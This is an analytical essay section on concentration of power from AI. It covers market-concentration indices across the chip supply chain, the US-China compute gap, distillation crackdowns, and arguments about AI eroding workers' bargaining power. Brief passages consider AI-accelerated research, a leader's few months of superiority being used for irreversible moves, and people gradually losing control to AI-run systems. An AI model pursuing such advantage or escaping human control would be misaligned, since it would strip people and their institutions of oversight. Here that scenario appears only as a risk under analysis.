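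The definition works least well for a supplier that serves everyone on equal terms. Such a supplier has power in Weber's sense because it could refuse to sell, but it doesn't meet the second condition while it keeps selling to everyone. Equal terms could still leave it with nearly all the profits, which Stead and Hobbs list as one route to dominance. It could also change the terms overnight. Marciniak's conditions are more useful here because they depend on whether customers could leave or appeal if the supplier stopped treating them equally.

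### Measuring concentration in the chip market

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

index = (share of firm 1)² + (share of firm 2)² + … + (share of firm n)²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one dominant firm scores higher than a market with several medium-sized firms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. According to Akimitsu, US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

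Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives companies' shares of AI chip shipments for the last quarter of 2025. It measures shipments in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100.

| Designer | Shipments, in H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 4,290 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
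| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 8 |

The squares add up to an index of about 4,800, so the market is about as concentrated as one with two equal firms. It looks even more concentrated when measured by sales value. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026. That share adds 6,889 to the index, and the remaining 17 percent can add at most 289, so the index is between about 6,900 and 7,200.

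The two measures differ partly because of how analysts price chips that a company makes for itself. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, values Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers, but Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. The share by value better shows who earns the money, while the share by capacity better shows how much computing the world could still buy if Nvidia stopped selling. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (November 2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. Chip design is far above the 1,800 mark on all these measures.

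A high score does not prove that a firm abuses its position. As Akimitsu notes, economists warn that concentration can rise because the most efficient firm outcompeted its rivals, and that the score depends on how the analyst defines the market. The index also does not measure dependence between firms. If two chip designers use the same factory, a customer who switches from one to the other still depends on that factory.

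### From chip factories to applications

Akimitsu calculated the index for most of the steps in producing AI. The table adds the chip-design figures worked out above and TSMC's share of advanced manufacturing from Stead and Hobbs.

| Layer | Largest share | Index | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 2025 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, about 90% | at least 8,100 | 2026 |
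| Advanced packaging, which joins chips to memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2025 |
| Chip design, by value | Nvidia, 83% | about 7,000 | early 2026 |
| Chip design, by capacity | Nvidia, 65.5% | about 4,800 | late 2025 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 2025 |
| Use of frontier models on one platform | top firm, 19% | about 1,150 | July 2026 |

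B1 is clearly true of chip manufacturing. One Dutch company makes the machines, one Taiwanese company makes most of the best chips, and three companies make all of the high-bandwidth memory. What these suppliers can do with their position depends on how much of the final cost they account for. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics:

percentage rise in the product's cost ≈ input's share of that cost × percentage rise in the input's price

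If a mineral makes up 1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only about 1 percent, so its producer's power comes from being able to cut off the supply. But hardware makes up most of the full cost of running AI, so a dominant chip designer can hurt its customers by raising prices as well as by refusing to sell.

No single actor controls all of these steps. Nvidia needs TSMC, and TSMC needs ASML. This spreads control across several firms and countries, which is some protection against any one of them taking over, but it also means any one of them could stop the others.

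Large data-center companies, often called hyperscalers, own most installed AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI, mainly because it designs its own chips. Stead and Hobbs attribute more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute to just Amazon, Microsoft and Google. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which put Meta's share at about a tenth and so leave at most about 60 percent for those three.

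AI developers often use compute that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, sometimes from competitors. Anthropic rents from Google, which has its own frontier models, and agreed to pay xAI, the maker of Grok, up to $15 billion a year for data-center capacity. A supplier could decline to renew such a contract, but it would lose a very large customer.

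Developers that try to reduce their reliance on Nvidia run into the same dependence. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy Google's chips, Oracle became the first other major cloud company to offer them, and Anthropic disclosed roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to them. This gives Nvidia a serious competitor in Google, which already owns more AI compute than anyone else.

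Frontier models look like the most competitive layer, and Akimitsu argues that there is too much worry about them in public debate. But the evidence on models is weaker than the evidence on chips. The usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to many companies' models, so they leave out use of the ChatGPT app. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter for *Economies of Open Intelligence* but decided against it, partly because it overrepresents models that developers cannot easily reach elsewhere. Akimitsu's other measure, an index of about 490 for 2025, is based on the number of frontier models each organization released, so a minor release from a small laboratory counts as much as the best model in the world.

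Compute and revenue figures suggest that a smaller group leads the field. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. B1 is therefore plausible for the few most capable models, but not for AI models in general, which hundreds of organizations produce.

Applications are the products people use directly, such as writing tools and customer-service bots. Counting them can understate concentration, because a hundred writing tools may all run on one company's model. Marciniak points out that a company can also build its own model into the office software, search engine or operating system it already sells. Customers who have adapted their data, security procedures and staff training to that system will then find it expensive to leave.

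Newcomers can still reach many users without building a model. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, up to August 2025. Among models less than a year old, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. It repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers, but repackagers depend on those developers continuing to publish models.

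### The compute gap between the United States and China

Frontier-model releases are much more concentrated by country than by organization. Akimitsu's concentration index for these releases is near 500 by organization, but by country it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. In 2025, Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 frontier models counted, and American organizations released 68.

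The United States and China are much less equal in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about a fourteenth of what the five American hyperscalers owned. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, but perhaps 100,000 of those reached China in 2024, which is small compared with a world total equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

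Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites. They measured the cooling equipment on the buildings, which shows roughly how much electricity the computers inside can use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips the buildings probably held. They estimated the site's capacity in November 2026 as the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

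National figures also show a large gap between the United States and China, and the cause seems to be chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) put total data-center capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. Chip output differs far more. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

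Huawei is unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to make much more high-bandwidth memory by 2028, but also expects Nvidia's chips to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made that year, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Chinese developers have made up part of the difference by renting chips abroad. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) cites a think tank's estimate that rented capacity could supply a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. The Commerce Department's November rule targets this practice. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule left everyone in China with less advanced compute.

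The American lead in compute is large and will probably last for several years. Private companies own the chips, so the lead does not automatically belong to the American government. Whether a government could direct those companies, or be directed by them, is part of the question of how economic control becomes political control.

### How a lead could sustain itself

Developing a frontier model costs roughly the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion:

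cost per user = development cost ÷ number of users + cost of serving each user

If development costs $10 billion, a company with 500 million users has to recover $20 from each, while a company with 5 million has to recover $2,000. The larger company can charge less and still have more money left for the next model.

Marciniak describes a loop in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers buys more compute. Anthropic's growth suggests how quickly this can happen. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total was growing about threefold.

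Epoch AI shows what would happen if those rates continued for two companies that start with a fifth of the world's AI compute:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The leaders would have about 41 percent of the world's compute after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. Epoch AI calls this illustration naive and says that rising costs would probably interrupt the growth. Spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leaders used most of the world's compute, they could keep growing fourfold only if total spending more than doubled every year, and no economy could afford that for long unless AI made it grow dramatically faster. The loop can therefore concentrate compute for a few years, but not indefinitely at this speed.

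AI that helps with AI research might make a lead last longer. Stead and Hobbs describe a case in which AI systems at one laboratory or in one country begin to improve themselves and suddenly open or widen a gap with everyone else.

When AI research speeds up, the leading developer can get further ahead in capability even if its rivals stay the same number of months behind. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader's research doubles in speed. The follower reaches the same point six months later and doubles its speed too, so it stays six months behind. But in those six months the leader has made what used to be a year's progress, so the gap between what the two systems can do has doubled. If the leader keeps its best research tools to itself and the follower never gets the same boost, the delay will grow too.

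### What wears a lead down

Falling prices are the strongest evidence that exclusivity won't last. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

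The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, by 66 percent per quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability only briefly before competition and better technology bring the price down. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, objected that part of the fall may be a subsidy, because investors are covering AI companies' losses. But a subsidy could hardly account for most of a 725-fold drop.

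The falling cost of running a model helps users more than it helps would-be competitors, who also have to train one. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four to five times a year, so competing at the frontier keeps getting more expensive even as the resulting models get cheaper to use. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that the leading companies are cutting their own costs, so a free model that matches last year's frontier has to compete with a leader's newer model that may be both better and cheaper to run.

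Open-weight models also limit exclusivity, because their developers cannot take them back. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40 to 60 percent of Hugging Face downloads before late 2022, but that their share later fell sharply. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers had 15.8 percent. But the weights alone are not enough to rebuild a model. The share of downloads that went to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, which leaves users more dependent on the original developers for the next version.

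Distillation has helped followers keep up. A developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. But a follower that relies on distillation needs access to the leader's model, and the leader can try to cut off that access.

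That began to happen in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have policed distillation much more aggressively since September, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, which Parekh summarizes in a later issue of the same newsletter. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give suspicious accounts weaker answers. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible.

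The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that these safeguards had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. Z.AI also released a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size, so scarcity may also push developers to be more efficient.

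These events are evidence for B2 because they show that the leaders and their government can weaken some of the forces that erode a lead. But the estimated effect is modest. Even by DeepSeek's pessimistic estimate, Chinese developers are less than a year behind.

Rivalry among the leading laboratories is harder for any one company to end. Anthropic had perhaps 70 percent of OpenAI's data-center power at the end of 2025 and was catching up, and Google and Meta can pay for frontier research with money from their other businesses. Users would have good reason to leave a laboratory that raised its prices or abused them. But this rivalry protects people only on the issues where the companies compete, and all four might accept the same government demand even while competing hard on price.

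### Does cheap access to older AI make up for exclusive access to the newest?

For many uses, exclusive access to the newest model gives its owner a short period of higher profits and little control over anybody else. A model that can explain a contract or tutor a child in algebra remains just as useful when a better one appears, and because its cost falls 13-fold each year, nearly everyone can soon afford it.

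Older models help much less when the outcome depends on being better than an opponent. Someone with the best system for finding flaws in software could exploit those flaws for months before defenders had a tool that could find them. The best system may give a similar advantage in military planning, financial trading and AI research. A laboratory can also use a new model internally before releasing it, so its advantage starts before the release date.

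Persuasion seems to be closer to the first group. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, extra training compute made models only slightly more persuasive. A campaign with last year's model would therefore be at a small disadvantage in each conversation. The disadvantage would be larger if its rival also owned the assistant that voters consult every day.

Companies with equally capable models would still differ in power if some had more chips, because those companies could run more copies. Publishing a model's weights would not remove this advantage. If Chinese companies and the five American hyperscalers had all used the same model at the end of 2025 and devoted all their own chips to it, the American companies could have run about fourteen times as many copies.

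Cheap access to older AI thus protects people well from a company that wants to overcharge for a widely useful service, but it doesn't protect them much from an actor who needs only a few months of superiority to do something irreversible, such as disabling a rival's defenses. In that case, it matters less that followers are six months behind than whether anyone else can detect and stop the attempt in that time.

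## Whether AI shifts income and bargaining power from workers to owners

The companies that own most of the world's AI chips still need people. They hire engineers and electricians, they sell to businesses that employ millions, and the governments that regulate them rely largely on taxes from people's work. Premise B3 is that AI weakens the bargaining power people get from working. If it does, whoever controls the chips and models will have less reason to keep everyone else content.

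Workers have leverage because an employer loses something when they leave. Strikes add to this leverage because an employer that could replace one person may be unable to replace everyone at once. Suppose a warehouse makes $100,000 a year from one worker's labor and pays $60,000 for it. If nobody else can do the job, the owner is better off paying any wage below $100,000 than losing the worker. Once a machine can do the job for $20,000 a year, the owner has no reason to pay more than that, even though the worker is as skilled as before.

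*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments, too, have relied on citizens for taxes, administration and military service. A government that wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

### Two arguments that AI removes this leverage

Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary, incremental progress in AI could remove people's leverage without anyone planning it. They make six claims:

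1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labor and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI pursues those rewards more effectively than people do.
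5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to shape policy and the policy makes it richer.
6. If all the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens.

Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on human review of every decision may lose customers to a faster rival that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from other governments. B3 depends mostly on the third claim. The sixth goes much further, implying that even AI's owners could lose control to the systems that manage their property. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people were still better than AI at many tasks, they would keep much of their leverage.

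In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) assume that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. They also assume that AI will do most jobs more cheaply than people can, and that a few companies and states will control it. They conclude that companies will earn their profits from AI and governments will tax those profits instead of wages. Spending on salaries, schools and welfare will then no longer bring a return, so the powerful will cut it, and people without incomes will be unable to stop them.

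The "curse" in the title refers to countries that rely on income from oil or minerals and depend less on taxing their citizens, which political scientists call rentier states. Drago and Laine propose government revenue as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to supply a share of revenue similar to oil's in those two countries, governments would depend much less on their citizens' work.

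Outcomes in oil states have varied widely, though. Drago and Laine themselves cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by one autocrat for decades, and both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's president and his circle kept most of the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

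Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway, by contrast, shared its wealth because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept both explanations but doubt that either gives much reason for optimism about AI. They argue that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolts hopeless, and that few countries are governed as well as Norway. AI could also replace officials and soldiers, whom oil states still need.

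The oil comparison therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Drago and Laine make. A government whose income doesn't depend on its citizens can neglect them, but whether it does depends on its institutions and on what citizens can threaten to do. The United States and Europe, where the AI industry will earn much of its income, had elections and courts long before AI, which makes them more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea in this respect.

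### Higher output with lower pay

Economists divide national income into labor's share, which goes to people for their work, and capital's share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and companies. Labor's share of American income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Total pay is simply:

total pay = output × labor's share

Suppose AI triples an economy's output from 100 to 300, after adjusting for prices. The effect on workers depends on their share of that output.

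| Case | Output | Labor's share | Total pay | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| AI replaces most human work | 300 | 10% | 30 | 270 |
| AI replaces about half of it | 300 | 30% | 90 | 210 |
| Human tasks remain a bottleneck | 300 | 60% | 180 | 120 |
| The bottleneck tightens | 300 | 70% | 210 | 90 |

If output triples while labor's share of income falls from 60 percent to 10 percent, total pay halves. With that growth, pay falls below its old level only if labor's share drops below 20 percent. If some essential tasks still require people, the same growth at least triples total pay.

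In the 30 percent case, workers are 50 percent richer than before, but the economy depends on them less. When markets are competitive, labor's share also indicates how much output falls when people work a little less. A 1 percent cut in labor reduces output by about 0.6 percent when labor's share is 60 percent, and by about 0.3 percent when it is 30 percent. A strike of a given size therefore reduces output by half as large a percentage as before. Workers could be better off and still have less leverage in the economy as a whole, although a few people in essential jobs, such as the technicians who keep data centers running, might have more than ever.

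Some economists expect competition to pass the gains from AI on to consumers. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) rejects the view that the boom serves only oligarchs, and cites studies that found large gains to households from e-commerce and fast internet access. AI prices have fallen quickly, which is a good reason to expect that people who keep their incomes will be able to buy more. But lower prices don't restore workers' ability to strike, and they also limit what people can charge for work that AI can do. A translator may save money on legal advice but lose more income because clients can translate their documents for almost nothing.

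### Whether people remain a bottleneck

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, argues that owners have not taken an ever larger share of income as they accumulated machines because machines need workers to use them. Without enough workers, additional machines become less valuable, as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, and each worker becomes more valuable. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the wealth of the rich tends to grow without limit, but Trammell and Patel think this mechanism prevented it.

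How well it works depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily companies replace workers with machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. In a standard model that starts from a 60–40 split:

capital income ÷ labor income = (40 ÷ 60) × (growth in capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If capital per worker quadruples and σ is 0.5, labor's share rises from 60 to 86 percent. If σ is 1, the share doesn't change. If σ is 2, it falls to 43 percent. So the same investment raises or lowers labor's share depending on whether σ is below or above 1.

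Past evidence suggests that σ is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labor in the United States. Even highly automated products contain a lot of human work when the whole supply chain is counted. Trammell said on Patel's podcast in June 2026 that, counted this way, capital's share of the value of American computers and electronics is only about 50 percent.

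Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor to rise once robots and AI can do everything a worker can, including building more robots. Firms could then add machines without adding workers. Past estimates can't rule this out, because they come from economies in which no machine could do a person's whole job.

Human work might also stay scarce because customers want a human to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this kind of work the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and art. About 40 percent of Americans worked on farms in 1900 and under 2 percent do now, because food became cheap and people spent their money on other things. Imas expects AI to make manufactured goods and routine services cheap in the same way, leaving people more to spend on human attention. Starbucks, for example, is hiring more baristas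 per store after concluding that it had automated too much. In experiments by Imas and Graelin Mandel, a human-made art print gained 44 percent in value when buyers learned that it was exclusive, compared with 21 percent for an AI-made one.

Even a mild preference for human work could be enough to keep labor's share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers a person whose satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, K, and human services, L:

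satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one. In a competitive market, the price of each good is proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit adds. If labor (L) stays at 1 while capital (K) grows from 1 to 5 to 10, labor's share of spending rises from 9 percent to 52 and then 99. The machines' share shrinks because people eventually have so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing to them.

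Trammell still doubts that this will happen. People keep inventing new things to buy, and some purchases, such as weapons and lawyers, keep their value because they help the buyer beat a rival. Time is also limited, so someone who spends an evening with a human performer gives up an evening of machine-made entertainment that may be far better. On the podcast, Trammell imagined a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that automation would lead people to spend all their money on singers, because they would want only so much yogurt and horse transport. Instead, people found other things to want, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

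Imas claims only that labor's share will not approach zero, though it may fall. As evidence, Imas notes that richer households already spend relatively more on labor-intensive goods. Someone replying on Imas's newsletter, apparently Trammell, objects that today's rich are a poor guide to future spending, just as a wealthy medieval household's spending would have been little help in predicting an ordinary American's budget today. Nobody has the data to settle this. Imas told Patel that economists would need to measure, job by job, how much extra people will pay to keep a human involved.

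But even if Imas is right about income, people might lose leverage over the state. A government that relies on miners, tax collectors and police officers could not easily survive a strike by them. If its factories, tax offices and police ran without human workers, it could survive a strike by people who still had jobs, such as baristas and therapists. B3 therefore depends on which jobs remain as well as how much they pay.

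### Who would own the machines

Most people who lost their wages would have little else to live on. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75, well above the highest on record for any country, South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

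They expect it to go higher, because people don't hold the same mix of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, and an ordinary house gains little value from automation. Stocks should gain much more, but in 2022 about 42 percent of Americans owned none. Young AI companies may gain most of all, and ordinary savers usually can't invest in them until they go public.

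Small differences in returns would then compound. If two fortunes start equal and one earns 8 percent a year while the other earns 5, the first will be about four times as large as the second after 50 years. Wealthy investors usually save more and have access to better investments. In the past, rising wages and new entrepreneurs kept old fortunes from taking an ever larger share of wealth, but Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove both. Nearly everything would eventually belong to the heirs of whoever was richest when full automation arrived, unless governments taxed capital heavily and coordinated across borders.

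Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share need not approach 100 percent. That would happen only if machines were perfect substitutes for people at every task, or if capital kept growing faster than labor forever. Owners keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation and the reward they require for waiting. AI hardware loses value quickly because better models replace it, so Albrecht suggests a depreciation rate of 30 percent a year, and adds 3 percent for waiting:

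required return = 30% + 3% = 33% a year

If the return on additional machines dropped below 33 percent, owners would stop adding them. Capital's share of income might settle at 70 or 80 percent, with workers receiving the rest.

Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone does not lead to the extreme outcome, but B3 doesn't depend on that outcome. A capital share of 70 percent would leave labor with 30 percent, half its current share, and in the example above that meant higher pay with less leverage. The high required return is also less reassuring than it looks, because the technical progress that makes old machines obsolete also makes new ones more productive. Albrecht agrees that these two results of progress have opposite effects and doesn't claim to know which is stronger.

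In *Dos Capital*, Zvi objects that both sides take for granted that humans will keep owning the capital, that AI systems will not acquire property, and that whoever holds power will respect anyone's property claims. Property rights have often failed to survive much smaller upheavals. Zvi also thinks that inequality matters less than either side supposes if everyone can live very well, but takes seriously the worry that large fortunes give their owners power. That would be harder to prevent if the rest of the population no longer had the leverage that comes from work.

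### Jobs and productivity so far

AI has not yet clearly reduced the number of jobs. On Patel's podcast, Imas pointed out that the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs was higher in 2026 than at any time except around 2000. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese outlet Yicai in July 2026 that there were signs of disruption among young workers and in certain industries, but not widely.

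Some large technology companies say they have laid people off because AI made them more productive. The economist Ilian Mihov told Yicai that this was an excuse and that the companies had hired too many people during and after the pandemic. An executive whose company had blamed AI for its layoffs admitted this to Mihov, though one admission is weak evidence about other companies. Mihov accepts that AI may have affected jobs in some fields, such as programming, but thinks that in many others it makes workers more useful. Hospitals, for example, want more radiologists now that AI helps each one read more scans.

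To isolate AI's part in any job losses, researchers would have to compare similar jobs or companies that differ mainly in how much AI they use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the broader evidence for the Federal Reserve and concluded that AI's effects on the labor market so far appeared small and somewhat mixed. They completed most of their analysis in June, so they would have missed changes over the summer and autumn.

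AI's effect on total output is small as well. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centers had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in stock prices, he estimated that GDP was 0.6 percent higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower than they would have been without the boom.

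These figures measure spending on AI, not the effects of companies using it. Building a data center creates jobs even if the computers inside it later replace workers, so the fall in unemployment is not evidence against B3. Furman also warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses and that other models would give different results.

Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better sign of whether machines are doing more. Furman considers the gains from AI so far "debatable and not large". In July, he told Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019. He predicted that annual productivity growth would rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent. At 2.5 percent a year, output per hour takes 44 years to triple, so the example of tripled output describes a far larger change than Furman expects.

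CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites an even less encouraging productivity measure, which excludes gains from working existing people and equipment harder. It rose by 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while ordinary labor productivity rose by about 2.5 percent. Carollo and colleagues likewise think the recent pickup has causes that predate generative AI. EIG, a research group, agrees that something else may have started the pickup but says AI could be contributing now.

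Slow adoption probably explains much of this. Carollo and colleagues report that most companies use AI lightly or not at all, and Furman guesses that perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to gain much from it. Telephone companies took about 20 years after 1920 to replace their operators, though the technology already existed. Delay gives workers time to change jobs and governments time to respond, but it can also make the harm harder to notice. Many of the operators ended up in worse-paid work, and Imas suggested on Patel's podcast that a slow loss of good jobs may be politically worse than a sudden one, because governments act quickly only when unemployment jumps.

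None of these figures measures bargaining power directly. Labor's share of income comes closest, but economists disagree about whether it has fallen in recent decades. Imas cited work showing that it hasn't fallen when the accounting rules are held constant. A clear fall over the next few years, especially in the industries that use AI most, would be much better evidence for B3 than companies' explanations for their layoffs.

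### Fortunes from AI companies

Wealth has shifted faster than wages. Herbst (2026) reports in *Fourteen to One* that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. At the end of the first day of trading, its roughly 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, slightly more than the $432 billion combined net worth of the poorest third of American households, about 45 million families.

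That is about $82 million for each founder or employee and $9,600 for each family. But the first average is misleading, because the co-founders alone held $163 billion. The comparison also depends on the share price, which fell 8.5 percent the next day and put the founders and employees behind again. And net worth subtracts debts, so the poorest third includes families whose debts largely offset their houses and savings.

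Share prices reflect expected profits, so Anthropic's value shows that investors expect AI to earn its owners a great deal. It does not show that other people's wages will be the source of that money, which could come from new products or from customers of older software companies. Many of the people who gained were also employees whose scarce skills gave them the bargaining power to win a share of the company, though only a few thousand people have that power.

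The national figures are less dramatic. Herbst cites Federal Reserve data showing that the richest 1 percent of households held 30.9 percent of American wealth at the end of 2024 and 32.5 percent in mid-2026, the highest share since the series began in 1989. The bottom half's share slipped from 2.4 to 2.3 percent, although its wealth grew by about 10 percent. Rising stock prices could explain much of this shift, and AI companies have driven much of the rise in stocks, but the data does not separate AI companies from other investments. It does support one part of Trammell and Patel's argument, that people who already own capital gain first when capital becomes more valuable.

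### Whether voters could take the money back

In a democracy, people who lost their wages could vote to tax the owners. In the case where total pay falls from 60 to 30, a tax of 11 percent on capital income would make up the difference. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would make redistribution easier in one respect, since governments would no longer have to worry that high taxes discourage people from working. But moving capital abroad would also become easier. Albrecht adds that while people still work alongside machines, a tax on capital could lower wages by reducing investment.

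A payment from the state replaces lost income but not the leverage that came with earning it. Workers who dislike their pay can stop working, while people living on a government payment can only vote, protest or go to court. Trammell and Patel suggest that people's power might instead come from their ability to cause destruction, which could remain widespread. That would be a dangerous basis for democracy, and Zvi reports Kulveit's objection that ordinary people's capacity for violence would count for little against machines.

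Pensioners show that votes can protect people who no longer work. They can't strike, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. But those governments also depend on millions of people who do work, many of them the pensioners' own children. No democracy has had to support nearly everyone from the profits of a few companies, so pensions are encouraging but limited evidence that votes would protect people in that situation.

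## How economic control could become political control

Voters could tax the owners of AI only if elections still decided what governments do. Premise B4 is that economic control becomes political control, and premise B5 is that existing checks, such as courts, legislatures, elections and rival companies, fail to prevent it.

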